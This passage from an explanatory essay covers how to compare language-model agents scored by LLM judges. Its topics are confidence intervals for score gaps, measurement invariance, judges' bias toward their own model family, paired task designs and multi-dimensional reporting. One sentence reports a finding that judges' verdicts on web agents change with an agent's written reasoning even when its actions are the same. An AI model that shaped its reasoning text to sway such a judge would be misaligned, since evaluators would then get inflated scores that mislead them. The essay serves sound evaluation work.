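Each explanation predicts a different result in a test that the researchers could run on the same models.

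| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The models reason equally well | Experts compare traces for the same simulated person without knowing which model wrote them | They prefer each model about equally often |
| The framework makes the traces alike | Run all four models without the five stages | The scores move apart |
| The bands are too coarse | Rescore the same traces on narrow yes/no criteria | The models differ on the criteria |
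| The judge gives most traces about 7.5 | Plant errors in some of the traces | The scores barely fall |

Several of these could be true at once. The comparison by experts matters most, but the study has no human check of its reasoning scores.

### What the ± figures could mean

The study doesn't define the figures after the ± sign, and the gap of 0.39 points between the best and worst models is hard to interpret without a definition. If two averages each come from n independent scores, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the gap between them is

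√[(s₁² + s₂²) / n].

If the figures are standard deviations across the eight batches that the researchers kept for each model, the standard error of the gap is √[(1.05² + 0.83²) / 8] = 0.47. The gap is then only 0.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.4. If they are standard deviations across the 400 days in those batches, and the days are independent, the standard error is 0.067. The gap is then 5.8 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.52. In both cases, the top two models, which are 0.01 points apart, are too close to tell apart.

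The paper gives conflicting clues about what its ± values describe. The match with phone data makes sense only for a group of days, so its ± probably describes differences between batches. But averages of 50 separately scored days should vary far less than the 1.05 reported for reasoning. Even if the judge gave only 0s and 10s, averages of 50 independent days with a mean of 7.63 would have a standard deviation of only √(7.63 × 2.37 / 50) = 0.60. The reasoning figures may therefore describe single days, or the judge may have given each batch one overall score, or something may have made the days within a batch alike.

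If days within a batch do resemble one another, the right answer lies between the two extremes. For batches of m days with a correlation of ρ between days in the same batch, the standard error grows by a factor of

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 50 days per batch, a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard error 2.4 times as large, so the gap falls from 5.8 standard errors to 2.4.

Dropping each model's best and worst batch protects the average from a freak result, but it also makes the scores look more consistent than they are. If batch scores follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the middle eight is only about 73% of the true one. Allowing for this reduces the gap on the batch reading from 0.8 to about 0.65 standard errors. Dropping batches can also hide a breakdown. A model that scored 7.5 in nine batches and 3 in the tenth would average 7.05 over all ten, but 7.5 by the study's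 method.

Even the wide interval wouldn't show that the models are equally good, because failing to detect a difference isn't evidence that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a design better suited to claims of similarity. It compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, includes cases with a known effect, and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as equivalence. If planners decided that half a point didn't matter, the whole interval for the Tongji gap would have to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 to show equivalence. The narrow interval extends slightly outside that range, and the wide one extends well outside it.

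### When the same score means the same quality

A precisely estimated gap between two models' scores can still mislead if the judge doesn't apply the same standard to both. Measurement invariance requires that two traces of equal quality have the same expected score, whichever model wrote them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), which discusses personality tests given to people and to language models, calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

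A simple model shows what can go wrong. Let q be the true quality of a trace, x its score and e a random error. For traces by model g,

x = a_g + b_g q + e.

Invariance requires a and b to be the same for every model. Suppose two agents both deserve a 6, and b is 0.8 for both, but a is 2.5 for one and 3.0 for the other, whose style raises the judge's scores. Their scores will average 7.3 and 7.8 even though their quality is the same. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only b to be the same. A developer could then compare how much each agent improved after an update that left its a unchanged, but couldn't tell which agent was better.

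Writing style is one reason invariance fails. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares judges' scores with reference judgments of quality and finds that a response's style affects how strongly judges favour their own work. Length may matter too, as the correlations in ResearchRubrics suggested.

Hidden reasoning makes models even harder to compare. Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none at all, so a judge may be comparing one agent's full reasoning with a summary of another's. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges' verdicts on web agents can change with the written reasoning even when the actions stay the same. To compare agents on the same kinds of evidence, the evaluator can show the judge only what every agent provides, such as tool calls, results and the final answer, but the score then covers less of the reasoning.

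Differences in tools can reverse a ranking. Akinpelu and colleagues gave seven models 30 of their harder energy tasks, once with specialised tools and once without. With the tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.55 out of 5 for its approach and Kimi K2.5 scored 2.85. Without them, Gemini scored 2.55 and Kimi 2.98. The judge may have applied the same standard throughout, since an agent without data does work less well. But the score reflects both the model and its tools, so comparing different models with different tools can't show how much of the gap is due to each.

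Small differences in the prompt also affect scores. The same researchers wrote 61 tasks in two versions, one of which named the source to use. Naming the source raised the seven models' scores for source quality by 0.9 to 2.0 points out of 5 but had no consistent effect on accuracy. Two agents given different versions could differ by more than a point on source quality because of the prompt alone.

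An evaluator can test a judge for invariance by holding the work constant. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) did this by generating customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings, so unstable model rankings would point to the judge. They concluded that judges don't transfer reliably to these languages when scoring qualities of a whole conversation. The same concern would apply if the Tongji models differed in how well they wrote the language of their traces.

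With enough scores, a statistical model can estimate the unfairness directly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) extends the Rasch model, which the essay audit also used, to test whether a judge is unusually severe towards particular groups. Its groups are the targets of possible hate speech, but an evaluator could substitute the agents under comparison:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ − μ.

The new term, μ, is a judge's extra severity towards one agent's work, and it must be zero for invariance to hold. Estimating μ requires scores from other judges or from humans, because extra severity and lower quality have the same effect on a single judge's scores.

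### Judges that favour related models

A judge may favour its own work or that of models from the same family, but comparing its support for its own family with its support for other families is a misleading way to measure this bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with no judge assessing its own answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge showed a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge almost none. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, so the measure mostly reflected quality.

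The researchers corrected it by holding the answers' family fixed and comparing judges:

F = P(f, f) − ⅓ Σ P(j, f),

where P(j, f) is the support that judge j gives to family f and the sum covers the other three judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so the two judges were equally biased. The average advantage across the four families was 6.7 points.

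Adjusting for quality, style and length barely changed the judges' estimated bias towards text from their own model family. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token to such text, and adjusting for this familiarity reduced the estimated bias by 61%. The judges were older models making head-to-head comparisons, which seem especially prone to favouritism.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges showed less self-preference when they checked separate criteria, but still showed some. They used 12 models both as judges and as the models being judged. To measure the bias, they took the rate at which a judge wrongly passes criteria that its own work fails, and divided it by the judge's average rate of the same error for unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and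 4% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

Judges can be biased even when the criteria are objective. On a coding benchmark, where tests establish whether each criterion holds, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but the mistakes behind it were uncommon, since GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly.

On HealthBench, the researchers compared each judge's scores with those of a panel of five judges and corrected for general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. But GPT-5 gave the related model GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points too few, and the Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found similar variation among older models: GPT and Claude judges tended to favour their families, Llama and Mistral judges didn't,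 and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly. The size and even the direction of the bias vary between judges, so an evaluator has to measure it for each one.

Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce judges' bias toward their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, although one would expect the bias to increase. Removing the rubric did not reduce it.

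A panel of judges from different model families helps more. In a test by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without removing it, as did dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed. They also found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time instead of the whole list. This is a small drawback to weigh against the weaker halo effect when each criterion is scored in a separate call.

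The Tongji judge, GPT-4o-mini, comes from a different family than the four models it scored, so the study avoids the most obvious source of bias, a judge scoring its own family's models. Akinpelu and colleagues used three judges, two of which, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, were also among the models being scored. They took the median of the three scores, which limits the effect of one biased judge. Those two models also had the lowest accuracy scores, which makes a strong bias in their own favour unlikely but doesn't exclude a small one.

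### Designing the comparison

Every agent should get the same tasks, prompts, tools and limits on time and spending. The evaluator can then analyse the differences task by task, which removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. If dᵢ is the difference between two agents' scores on task i, and d̄ is the average difference over n tasks, the standard error of d̄ is

√[Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))].

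*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this paired formula and extends the approach to more than two models. If the best and worst Tongji models had simulated the same 400 people, and their scores had a correlation of 0.5 across people, pairing would reduce the standard error from 0.067 to 0.048. Without pairing, the researchers would need nearly twice as many days for the same precision. Dropping batches separately for each model would undermine the pairing, because the averages might no longer cover the same people.

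Repeated runs of one task aren't independent evidence, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole tasks with all their runs when it calculates a confidence interval. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software agents, compared two systems on 60 tasks with three runs each. One system passed where the other failed in 21 of the 180 pairs of runs, and the reverse happened in 15. A test that treated the tasks as the units gave a p-value of 0.52, which means two equally good systems would show a gap at least this large about half the time.

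According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the usual confidence intervals become unreliable below a few hundred data points. Comparing more models also requires more tests, since four models form six pairs and seven form 21. Unless the evaluator corrects for the number of tests, some gaps may look significant by chance.

Scoring more tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ignoring variation between judge models and prompts made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Suppose the gap between two Tongji models varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With 400 independent days per model and one judge, the standard error of the gap is √(0.067² + 0.2²) = 0.21, so the 0.39-point gap is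 1.8 standard errors. With five judges, the standard error is √(0.067² + 0.2²/5) = 0.11, and the gap is 3.5 standard errors.

However, averaging several judges' scores doesn't produce a universal scale. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score company earnings calls on 13 qualities, such as clarity and uncertainty. The average rank correlation between models was only 0.52. Combining the models' scores made the rankings more stable for most qualities, but score levels still depended on which models were in the panel.

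Scores from different studies are therefore rarely comparable, even if the studies all report a number out of 10. Scores depend on the judge's version and the form of the rubric. In Sunkavalli's audit, replacing five separate dimensions with a single overall score changed the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

Human checks should cover every model, since a judge's error rates may differ between agents. If the judge scored LLAMA-2 0.9 points higher than the experts did and Bloom 0.5 points higher, that alone would account for the 0.39-point gap. The checks should also cover each dimension separately. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged coding traces with a balanced accuracy of 87.8% on planning but 72.1% on tool use, so it could detect a difference in planning and miss an equally large one in tool use.

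The published result should be a profile of each agent with an interval for every dimension. Akinpelu and colleagues report their results this way and deliberately don't combine them. Three of their seven models each lead on one dimension:

| Model | Accuracy (0–1) | Approach (1–5) | Sources (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.74 ± 0.16 | 2.77 ± 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 3.69 ± 0.17 | 4.02 ± 0.28 |
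| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 3.94 ± 0.11 | 2.72 ± 0.23 |

The intervals for accuracy overlap, but the models may still differ in accuracy. All three did the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could estimate the differences more precisely.

If readers need a single ranking, the evaluator should calculate it under several defensible sets of weights. With all three dimensions scaled from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, GPT-5.2 averages 0.67 and Gemini 0.58. Gemini moves ahead only when accuracy gets more than 75% of the weight, with the rest split equally between the other two dimensions. Without the score for sources, GPT-5.2 ranks last of the three models. Its lead therefore depends on how much a reader values traceable sources. A bank checking every figure might weight them more heavily than an analyst making a rough estimate.
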